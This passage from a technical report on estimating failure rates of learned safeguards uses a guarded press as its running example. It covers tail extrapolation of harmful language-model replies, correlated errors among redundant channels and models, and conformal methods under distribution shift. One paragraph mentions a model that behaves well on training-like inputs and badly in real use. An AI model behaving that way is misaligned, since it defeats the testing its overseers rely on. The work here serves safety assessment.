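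Later work on vehicles has mostly reported direct checks. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which uses the same kind of directed simulation, reports that its ordinary traffic model produces realistic crash rates and crash types. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in its generated crashes with the mix in real records, and reports a closer match than another generator achieved. One of its measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each type's real and generated shares. If 60% of real crashes and 50% of simulated ones are rear-end collisions, and all the others are side impacts, the distance is 0.1. This distance doesn't measure how often crashes happen, so it could be zero even if the simulated crash rate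 were wrong.

A simulator that matches human crashes may still miss an automated car's own failures. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) chooses its dangerous manoeuvres by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash. If an automated car fails in situations where a human would not, the test will rarely produce those situations.

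Simulated crash rates can also leave out perception failures. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashes 4.16 × 10⁻³ times per mile, about 2,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave Autoware's planning software the true positions of surrounding objects, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors, such as a camera missing a pedestrian. Validating the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates would require comparing the estimate with Autoware's crash rate on real roads, although the paper treats the estimate itself as validation.

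### Extrapolating from the highest scores

If a test produces no failures at all, the near failures may still contain information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used them to forecast the worst case among many more requests than they had tested. They measured the probability *p* that each request draws out a harmful reply and converted it into a score:

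ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the tail of many distributions has a simple form. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

Suppose the top 1% of requests have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast for the worst request is about 0.2% among 10,000 requests and 1.7% among 100,000. If the second measurement had been 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been only 0.3%.

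In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

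A curve can fit most of the data well and still be badly wrong about the tail. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Its average error in forecasting how often high-risk requests occur was a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, compared with six or seven for the tail method.

These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. Its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they covered at most 10,000 requests.

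Angell and colleagues have since reduced the computation needed to estimate the probability for each request. They also used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst case in the other 70%, with good results. The split was random, so the 30% included about seven or eight rewordings of each original request, which made the task easier than forecasting for new subjects.

### Extrapolating inside the model

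In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolation on three very small language models and eight artificial distributions of input text. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). To check the estimates, they measured the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using 4.3 billion random inputs per model and distribution. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs. The measured values are themselves rough at the bottom of the range, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

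Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the token. Their main extrapolation method split the model's internal activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent. Importance sampling did better than this method overall, and both did better than random sampling. A simpler extrapolation, which assumed a bell curve, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

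The scoring rule penalized underestimates more heavily than overestimates, with a penalty of 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero would have been infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this adjustment with a score that stays finite at zero. They also applied multilevel splitting to the model's activations. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the older extrapolation on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. For a request to test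 less often, an overestimate is the safer mistake, though it may lead the operator to run some unnecessary tests.

### When a different mechanism governs the tail

Extrapolation assumes that whatever causes the near failures also causes the failures. Suppose the press detector's confidence falls steadily as glare increases, and extrapolating from the tail of 1,000 tests gives a forecast of one miss in a million entries. But suppose the camera also freezes on one entry in 10,000 and keeps sending an old image of the empty press. The channel's true pfd is then about 10⁻⁴, or 100 times the forecast. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 tests includes a freeze, so the fit would probably look as good as it would if the camera never froze.

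Learned systems can also fail suddenly. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility that a model behaves well whenever its inputs look like training data and badly when they look like real use, which ordinary test scores would not reveal. They suggest estimating the probability of failure over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet in use, but the methods so far handle only simple artificial text.

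An assessor can check part of an extrapolation by fitting the tail to 1,000 tests and comparing the forecast with the next 9,000. A good match supports the forecast up to about 10,000 demands but provides little evidence about a cause that appears once in a million. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, with requests from the same source throughout. For the press, the assessor should estimate known sudden failures, such as a frozen camera, separately and add them to the forecast for glare.

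## Estimating how often learned safeguards fail together

Suppose the press has two cameras instead of a camera and a light curtain, with detectors from different makers, and each detector misses 1% of hands. These two rates do not determine how often both miss the same hand. If each detector catches every hand that the other misses, the joint failure probability is zero. If they miss exactly the same hands, it is 1%. For any two channels with failure probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the joint failure probability lies between

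max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) and min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

Adding equally reliable layers lowers the probability that all of them fail together if their failures are independent, but it does not lower the upper limit on that probability. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten layers that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

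If ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses, the joint failure probability is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two detectors each miss 1% of hands and their failures are independent (ρ = 0), the probability that both miss the same hand is 10⁻⁴. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 3.1 × 10⁻³, so the second detector misses 31% of the hands that the first one misses. Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the independent figure.

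### Demands that are hard for both detectors

Detectors can fail together even if they share no code or training images, because some hands are hard to see. Eckhardt and Lee worked out this effect for ordinary programs in 1985. They treated a program as a random draw from all the programs a development process might have produced. For a detector, these would be the versions its maker could have trained with other images or other random starting values.

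Let θ(*x*) be the share of those versions that miss demand *x*. If the two detectors are separate draws, both miss that particular demand with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the operational profile gives

joint failure probability = Σ P(*x*) · θ(*x*)² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the probability that both detectors would fail on a demand if their failures were independent. The variance is added to this and cannot be negative, so two detectors made in the same way will, on average, fail together at least as often as independent ones, and equally often only if every demand is equally hard.

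In the running example, 95% of entries are easy and a detector misses 0.1% of them, while 5% are hard and it misses 18.1% of them. If this holds for both detectors, the joint failure probability is

0.95 · 0.001² + 0.05 · 0.181² = 1.6 × 10⁻³

This is 16 times the independent figure and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. Nearly all of it comes from the hard entries.

Two groups may be too few, because hard entries can differ among themselves. In each row below, a detector misses 18.1% of hard entries and 1% of all entries:

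| Difficulty within the hard group | Joint failure probability |
|---|---|
| Every hard entry has an 18.1% chance of a miss | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Half have a 36.2% chance and half have none | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Detectors always miss 18.1% of them and never miss the rest | 9.1 × 10⁻³ |

An assessor who divides the demands into a few groups and assumes that difficulty is uniform within each will therefore underestimate how often the safeguards fail together. Using finer groups reduces this error but leaves fewer failures in each group to estimate from.

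### Detectors that find different demands hard

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to channels built by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance:

joint failure probability = (mean of θ₁) · (mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

A covariance can be negative, so the pair can do better than independence. Suppose the second camera at the press detects heat. Dark gloves don't trouble it, but it misses 18.1% of hands in front of a hot workpiece, which is the background in another 5% of entries. Each camera misses 0.1% of all other entries. If dark gloves and hot workpieces never occur together, the joint failure probability is

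0.90 · 0.001² + 2 · 0.05 · 0.181 · 0.001 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁵

or about a fifth of the independent figure. If dark gloves are as common in front of hot workpieces as elsewhere, the covariance is zero and the figure returns to 10⁻⁴. If workers put on dark gloves whenever they handle hot pieces, both cameras find the same entries hard and the figure is 1.6 × 10⁻³ again.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies both models to AI systems that write and check software. It proposes reporting the observed joint failure rate divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. This ratio is 16 for the two ordinary cameras and 0.19 for the ordinary and heat cameras when their hard cases never coincide. Ghanem argues that using separate suppliers does not guarantee a low ratio, because two firms can train on the same public data or start from the same base model. The article is conceptual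 and reports no new measurements.

The formula also applies when one channel is a person, as when a radiologist and an AI system read the same scan. Ghanem points out that someone who sees the system's result before forming a judgement is no longer an independent check on it.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority result. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it with AI.

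Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of a Pascal program that decided from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. They did not communicate with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs, and it failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits was wrong. Several versions failed on the same input more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the difference was statistically significant. A few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry, caused most of these shared failures.

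People still disagree about what caused the shared faults. In the mailing-list post *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Thomas (2026) recalls Knight and Leveson's explanation that people taught in similar ways make the same mistakes. Bishop later pointed to gaps and ambiguities in specifications. The Shape of Code blog post *reliability via n version programming* (2026) notes that others replicated the result with varying amounts of overlap. It adds that people often blame the shared specification, though its writer knew of no published study that had tested this.

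Labelled training images largely specify what a learned detector should detect. If two makers buy the same images with the same wrong labels, both detectors could learn the same fault, however different their networks are.

The experiment also does not show that redundancy is useless. Hatton later argued that several versions can improve reliability even if they are not independent. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018), Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note that the diverse flight-control systems of Airbus aircraft have flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure. They add that the software may simply have failed very rarely, in which case diversity contributed little to that record.

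### Programs written by AI

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million-input test, 27 of those 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

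That ratio of 3.7 greatly understates the problem for a safeguard with two channels, because the 429 counts each input once however many programs fail on it, and one very poor program accounts for most of the 115. The published counts fit a simple pattern in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others share ten more. If the pattern is right, two programs picked at random fail together on about 57 inputs in a million, compared with 0.1 if failures were independent. A single program fails on 387 inputs on average, so adding a second would then cut failures about sevenfold instead of about 3,800-fold.

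Most of these faults were in one geometric calculation. The program has to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many versions used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the coding systems.

Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence for N-version programming with AI, because majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain comes from outvoting the worst program. Without that program, single programs would average 173 failures and groups of three about 136. Ron and colleagues also tested only one specification and ran each combination of system, model and language once.

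*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that 12 models wrote for 224 programming problems. On average, 66% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain, and 72% did so on tests at the limits of the allowed inputs. Voting among three programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of those expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of that expected under independence. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

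These percentages should not be applied directly to other tasks, because Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that most programs solved or that most failed. Their baseline also treats every test as equally hard, so the excess over it includes the Eckhardt–Lee effect as well as any mistakes peculiar to AI. The combined excess is the right quantity for estimating a joint failure probability, because a press operator is equally unprotected whichever of the two causes the safeguards to fail together.

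### Shared errors in language models' answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering over 350 language models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on another, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models.

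*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

This kind of agreement leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it is not a joint failure probability. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing, even though both have failed. A safeguard that either stops the press or doesn't can miss a hand in only one way, so two detectors that both miss always agree.

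*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of agreement between models that corrects for their accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement is high even without dependence. The measure divides the agreement above this chance level by the maximum possible agreement above it. For two yes-or-no detectors with equal miss rates, judged only on their final outputs, it equals ρ in the formula above.

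Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This could cancel the benefit of better channels. Suppose both press detectors improve from missing 1% of hands to 0.5%. If the correlation between their misses also rises from 0.16 to 0.5, the joint failure probability rises from 1.6 × 10⁻³ to 2.5 × 10⁻³. The improved pair is less safe than the original once the correlation exceeds about 0.32.

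Using safeguards from different suppliers may not make them much less likely to fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a less accurate one whose weights are public. If two channels each miss 1% of cases, a correlation of 0.07 still makes joint failure about eight times as likely as it would be if their failures were independent. But the judges erred much more often than a good safeguard does, and a correlation measured at a high error rate may not hold at a low one.

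Other measurements vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three providers, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation between models is unavoidable, because an unpredictable event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 among one group of models but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. That comparison used 62 tasks, so sampling error alone would allow a true correlation anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36. An assessor should not apply a correlation from one of these studies to another pair of models or another task.

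### Hard demands or shared training

An assessor can estimate how often detectors fail together by carefully grouping demands by difficulty, if the detectors fail together only because some demands are hard. If shared training also causes mistakes on demands that look easy, this estimate will miss some of the joint failures. The evidence is mixed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* adjusted for difficulty, measured by how a separate set of models did on each item, and found that the correlation between leading models stayed almost the same. Its experiment could not identify the cause of that correlation.

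In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) studied models that first classify network traffic and then name the type of attack. The correlation between errors in the two steps ranged from about zero to 0.78, depending on the task. Using the same model for both steps added no dependence beyond that caused by sample difficulty. Li also found that badly chosen labels can create a false correlation. When the first answer determined which answers were available in the second step, the measured correlation was close to 1 regardless of what the models had learned.

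With three or more channels, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the channels fail together. Suppose each of three detectors misses 1% of hands and each pair misses 0.1% together. The share of hands that all three miss could then be anywhere from zero to 0.1%.

Real models can fail together at rates near the top of such a range. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two sets of questions. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions (3.3%) in one set and six of 200 (3.0%) in the other. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted 0.11% and 0.50%. The counts are small, but even the lower ends of the 95% intervals, 1.9% and 1.1%, are well above the predictions. Some answer keys may also be wrong, which would make all the models appear to fail together.

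### Good safeguards leave few joint failures to count

A correlation is undefined if one of the two channels never fails. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, this was true of 615 of the 761 pairs of programs in different languages, despite a million tests. The press's assessor would have far fewer. In 10,000 test entries, the expected numbers of misses are:

| Miss rate of each detector | Misses by each detector | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses if they miss the same hands |
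|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The test can easily distinguish independence from complete dependence at a miss rate of 1%, but at 0.01% there is a 37% chance of seeing no misses, even if the detectors are identical.

The assessor can avoid the question of dependence by testing the pair as a single safeguard. About 30,000 entries without a joint miss would give 95% confidence that the joint failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, however correlated their failures are. This works for modest claims, but supporting a claim of 10⁻⁸, the joint failure probability of two detectors that each miss one hand in 10,000 and fail independently, would take 300 million entries.

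Another approach is to collect hands that the first detector missed and show them to the second. If the second detector catches all of 20, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses less than 14% of the hands the first one misses. Showing that it misses less than 1% takes 299 such hands, all caught by the second detector. If the first detector misses 1% of hands, collecting 299 misses takes about 30,000 ordinary entries, so this approach has no advantage unless the tester finds misses faster through directed sampling and weights them to correct for that sampling.

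Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, recommends recording all four possible outcomes of a demand: both channels work, only the first works, only the second works, or neither works. Recording only whether the system worked loses the evidence about whether the channels fail independently. Ordinary operation of the press often leaves no record of a hand entering when both cameras miss it. Suppose the log shows 9,800 entries that both cameras caught and 100 that each caught alone. If the cameras fail independently, they both missed about one more entry. But the log would look the same if they had both missed 100. A staged test with a dummy hand would distinguish the two cases.

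### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby proposed a way to multiply two small probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain, channel A is complex and has faults, so the assessor estimates its probability of failure on demand (pfd). Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may have no faults. For B, the assessor estimates the probability of non-perfection, which is the chance that B has a fault that would make it fail on some demand, however rare.

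1. If B is perfect, the two channels never fail together.
2. If B is not perfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does.
3. The channels can then fail together only if A fails on the demand and B is imperfect.

This gives

joint failure probability ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is not perfect)

Multiplying the two probabilities requires that, once both are known, A's failure on a random demand be independent of B's imperfection. This is easier to accept than the assumption that A and B fail independently. A demand that makes A fail may well be hard for B too, but it cannot change whether B has a fault, which was determined when engineers built B.

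For the press with its original light curtain, A is the camera and B is the program in the curtain's controller. If the camera misses 1% of hands and the controller's program has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the bound is 10⁻⁴. This equals the figure for the two cameras if their failures are assumed to be independent, but the argument for it is much stronger.

The bound covers only faults in B's design, but a relay can weld shut even if the program is perfect. Popov considers it reasonable to treat a hardware failure in one channel as independent of a software failure in the other. If the curtain's hardware fails on 0.5% of demands, that adds 0.01 × 0.005, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, to the bound. The analyst still has to add causes that disable both channels, such as the bridged relays. The beta-factor model covers these shared causes.

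B must also be perfect at the job that safety requires. Even a program that handles every broken beam correctly can't protect a hand that reaches around the light curtain.

### Evidence that the simple channel has no faults

Assessors rarely know either probability exactly. A later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo lets them multiply the upper bounds on the two probabilities and add the doubts about each bound. Suppose 149 entries without a failure give an assessor 95% confidence that the camera's probability of failure on demand is below 2%, and other evidence gives 90% confidence that the controller's chance of being imperfect is below 1%. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the joint failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, again ignoring hardware failures. That may be too little confidence for a regulator, and more camera testing cannot raise it above 90% because the 10%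 doubt about the controller would remain.

The probability of non-perfection is hard to estimate because it describes a development process rather than a single program. The evidence for it is the number of earlier programs from the same process that were perfect. Under the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, an estimate of 1% requires 98 earlier programs, all of them perfect. Nobody can confirm that a program was perfect, only that it has run for a long time without failing. For a simple controller, a formal proof and a review of the requirements are more practical evidence, though either may contain mistakes.

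Popov also found that the worst-case assumption can lead a Bayesian calculation to conclude from one camera miss that the whole system can never fail. The assumption is that an imperfect B always fails when A does. If the camera (A) misses a hand in a test and the light curtain (B) catches it, the assumption therefore implies that B is perfect. Learned channels miss often enough for this to happen in almost any test. The assessor can avoid this error by using the camera's record only to estimate the camera's pfd, and basing the claim about the controller on separate evidence.

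If the controller fails because of a design fault, the probability that it is imperfect becomes 1, and the bound rises to the camera's probability of failure on demand. The owner then can't use this argument to show any benefit from redundancy until engineers fix the controller and justify a new claim.

The arrangement is still attractive when the learned channel is likely to change. Ghanem recommends measuring dependence again after any update to either of two models. With a simple second channel, an update to the camera affects only one factor in the bound. If the update raises the camera's pfd from 1% to 10%, the bound rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and the assessor can calculate this without measuring a correlation.

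## Estimating failure rates when inputs, use or the model change

The press camera's miss rate can rise even if its software doesn't change. Suppose more of the workshop's jobs call for dark gloves, so that hard entries rise from 5% to 10% of all entries. The detector still misses 0.1% of easy entries and 18.1% of hard ones, but its overall miss rate rises from 1% to 1.9%. With two such cameras, the probability that both miss an entry, which depends on the squares of the easy and hard miss rates, doubles from 1.6 × 10⁻³ to 3.3 × 10⁻³.

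A change in the mix of inputs leaves much of the old evidence usable. Two other kinds of change leave less:

| What changes | Example at the press | What the assessor can keep from old tests |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | More jobs need dark gloves | The miss rate for each kind of entry |
| The relation between input and correct answer | A new rule says the press must also stop for hand-held tools | The images, but not all their labels |
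| The model | Release 13 replaces release 12 | The images and labels, but not the detector's outputs |

Under the new rule about tools, an image of tongs in the opening looks the same as it did last year, but the correct answer is now to stop. If one demand in 50 involves a tool and no hand, and the detector ignores tools, its miss rate rises from 1% to about 3%. Comparing old images with new ones would not reveal this increase, so someone has to notice that the rule has changed and relabel the images.

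### Reweighting old results for a new mix

Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift, provided that each input keeps the same correct answer. An assessor can then correct the old test results by giving each old input *x* the weight

*w*(*x*) = P_new(*x*) / P_old(*x*)

This is the same correction as in importance sampling, except that the data come from last year's use instead of a directed test. Suppose the old test had 10,000 entries, and the camera missed about 10 of the 9,500 easy ones and 90 of the 500 hard ones. Each entry is weighted by its group's new share of entries divided by its old share. Easy entries get a weight of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and hard entries get 0.10/0.05, or 2. The weighted misses come to about 190 in 10,000, or 1.9%.

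The correction becomes less precise as the new mix differs more from the old one. If half the entries became hard, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the 500 old hard entries. The 10,000 old entries would then give an estimate about as precise as one from 1,100 new entries.

Reweighting old test results fails for inputs that the old data do not contain. Suppose wet gloves make up 1% of the new entries and the old test had none. The ratio of their new share to their old share then has a zero denominator, and no weight can make up for the missing tests. The assessor can still calculate limits on the overall miss rate. If the camera misses 1.9% of the other entries, the overall rate is between about 1.9%, when it catches every wet glove, and 2.9%, when it misses them all. Narrowing that range requires tests with wet gloves.

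The weights are also valid only if the new hard entries are like the old ones. If the extra dark gloves all appear on the night shift, in worse light, the detector may miss far more than 18.1% of them.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a decision threshold from past data so that errors stay below a chosen rate on average. It needs no assumption about how the model works inside. For the press, an engineer could proceed as follows:

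1. Collect 999 entries of a hand that the maker did not use for training, and record the detector's confidence on each.
2. Sort the confidences and take the tenth lowest as the threshold.
3. Stop the press whenever the detector's confidence reaches that threshold.

If the next entry comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The detector misses it only if it ranks among the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is 1%. The calculation assumes that the old and new entries are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability.

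The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 entries that the engineer might have collected. With one particular set, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. The 1% is also an average over kinds of entry. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage does not imply coverage of every subgroup. For example, a detector that misses 18.1% of dark gloves can still meet a 1% target.

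When the mix changes, the condition no longer holds. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), weighting the old scores by the ratio of new to old probabilities restores the guarantee if the ratio is known. In practice, someone has to estimate the ratio. For the press, the old hard entries would count double, and the threshold would drop until the average miss rate was 1% again. The press would also make more unnecessary stops.

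If the ratio is unknown, a weighted total variation distance between the old and new data limits the loss of coverage. In the simplest form of this limit, no event's probability can change by more than the distance between the two distributions. If the share of hard entries rises by five percentage points and the share of easy ones falls by the same amount, the distance is 0.05, so the miss rate could be at most 6%. The true rate in the example is 1.9%, so the limit is safe but loose. It also requires an upper bound on the size of the shift.

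In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) derive a lower limit on coverage for new, unlabelled data. Their method uses the classifier's own predictions as labels and assumes that the shift is bounded. On standard sets of small images, it reduced the loss of coverage but gave larger, less specific prediction sets. The method is risky for a safeguard because a detector that confidently mistakes a new kind of glove for an empty press will label its own misses as correct.

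Coverage can fall far below its target in real data. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 case study of COVID-19 data, aimed for 90% coverage and found between 83.6% and 99.9% on validation data, but between 12% and 100% at test time. An adaptive method, which keeps adjusting the threshold as errors come in, restored average coverage but gave much less informative answers. At the press, such a method could react only after somebody had recorded a miss.

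Adjusting a threshold can itself cause a shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a system's behaviour changes when it updates its own safety margins, so the earlier guarantee may no longer apply. If a lower threshold makes the press stop more often, operators may start reaching in faster or from the side.

### Separate estimates for each situation

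An assessor who keeps separate records for each kind of condition can recalculate the overall failure rate whenever the mix of conditions changes. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) does this for learned components. It divides the conditions of use into situations, such as rain at night, and counts the successes and failures in each. If a system estimates an 80% probability that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather.

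They tested the method on a detector that finds people in road images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The estimates add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count for each situation, so five out of 22 becomes six out of 24, or 25%. The true rate in fog could plausibly be between 8% and 45%. That range may be too narrow, because the method counts each person as a separate trial, and several of the 22 people may have been in the same image.

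Combining the estimates for each situation gave the same overall rate as pooling all the data, as expected, because both calculations used the dataset's mix of situations. The combined estimate's stated uncertainty was about 21 times as large, because it accounted for how little was known about the rare situations.

Misclassified cases can easily distort an estimate based on a small sample. Herd and colleagues simulated a system that misjudges the weather by moving some clear-day results into the records for other situations. If 1% of the clear-day cases were recorded as fog, the estimated detection rate in fog would double to about 51%.

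Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation, cannot account for situations that nobody has defined, and never discounts old results. They also note that the number of situations multiplies with each new condition, so many will have almost no data.

Shrinking old counts, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 each month, reduces the influence of ageing data but also limits how low a failure rate the record can support. With 500 new demands a month, the discounted total never exceeds 2,500, however long the system runs. By simple counting, 2,500 demands without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a probability of failure on demand no lower than about 0.12%.

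### Why accident-free driving can make an estimate worse

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, adds uncertainty about the mix of operating conditions. In his invented example, a car drives in five conditions. The assessor has prior beliefs about the accident rate in each condition and the share of driving done in each, and updates both as the miles accumulate.

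Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident. The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, from 6.6 to 4.7 accidents per 1,000 miles in the worst one. However, 127 of the 500 miles are in that condition, which the assessor had expected to make up only 10% of driving, so the estimate of its share rises to about 23%.

The second change outweighs the first, so the expected accident rate over all conditions, calculated from Popov's figures, rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles. If the assessor had kept the original mix of conditions, the rate would have fallen to 1.95. In a model that ignores conditions, the only new evidence is 500 miles without an accident, which can only lower the expected rate.

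Popov also compared his result with conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior consistent with a few stated beliefs. The assessor was initially 41% confident that the accident rate was below two per 1,000 miles. After the 500 miles, this confidence rose to 54% with the conservative method but fell to 36% with Popov's model. He concludes that the conservative method may not be conservative. This is a fair warning about changing conditions, but the method's worst-case guarantee applies only to a single, constant rate.

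Whether the more pessimistic answer is right depends on why the cars drove where they did. If the 500 miles were ordinary use, the assessor has learned that bad conditions are more common than expected. If a test team sought out bad weather, the assessor should update the accident rates but not the mix of conditions, because the miles are not evidence of how common bad weather will be in future use. The result is also sensitive to the weight of the prior. Popov gave the original mix the weight of only 100 miles, so the 500 new miles easily outweighed it.

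His model treats the conditions as unrelated, so good results on motorways do not improve the estimate for city streets. Using a single overall rate instead assumes that a mile driven anywhere is equally good evidence about every condition. The conditions are probably partly related, because one fault may cause failures in several of them.

### Replacing independence with a stated doubt

Estimating reliability from a count of failure-free demands normally assumes that the outcome of one test does not affect the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let assessors state how much they doubt this assumption.

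They describe the tests with two numbers. The first, *x*, is the pfd. The second, λ, is the chance that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. The probability of *n* demands without a failure is then

(1 − *x*) · [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent and the probability of passing all *n* is the usual (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, and the probability is 1 − *x*, however many tests there are. A safeguard with a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would then have a 99.98% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

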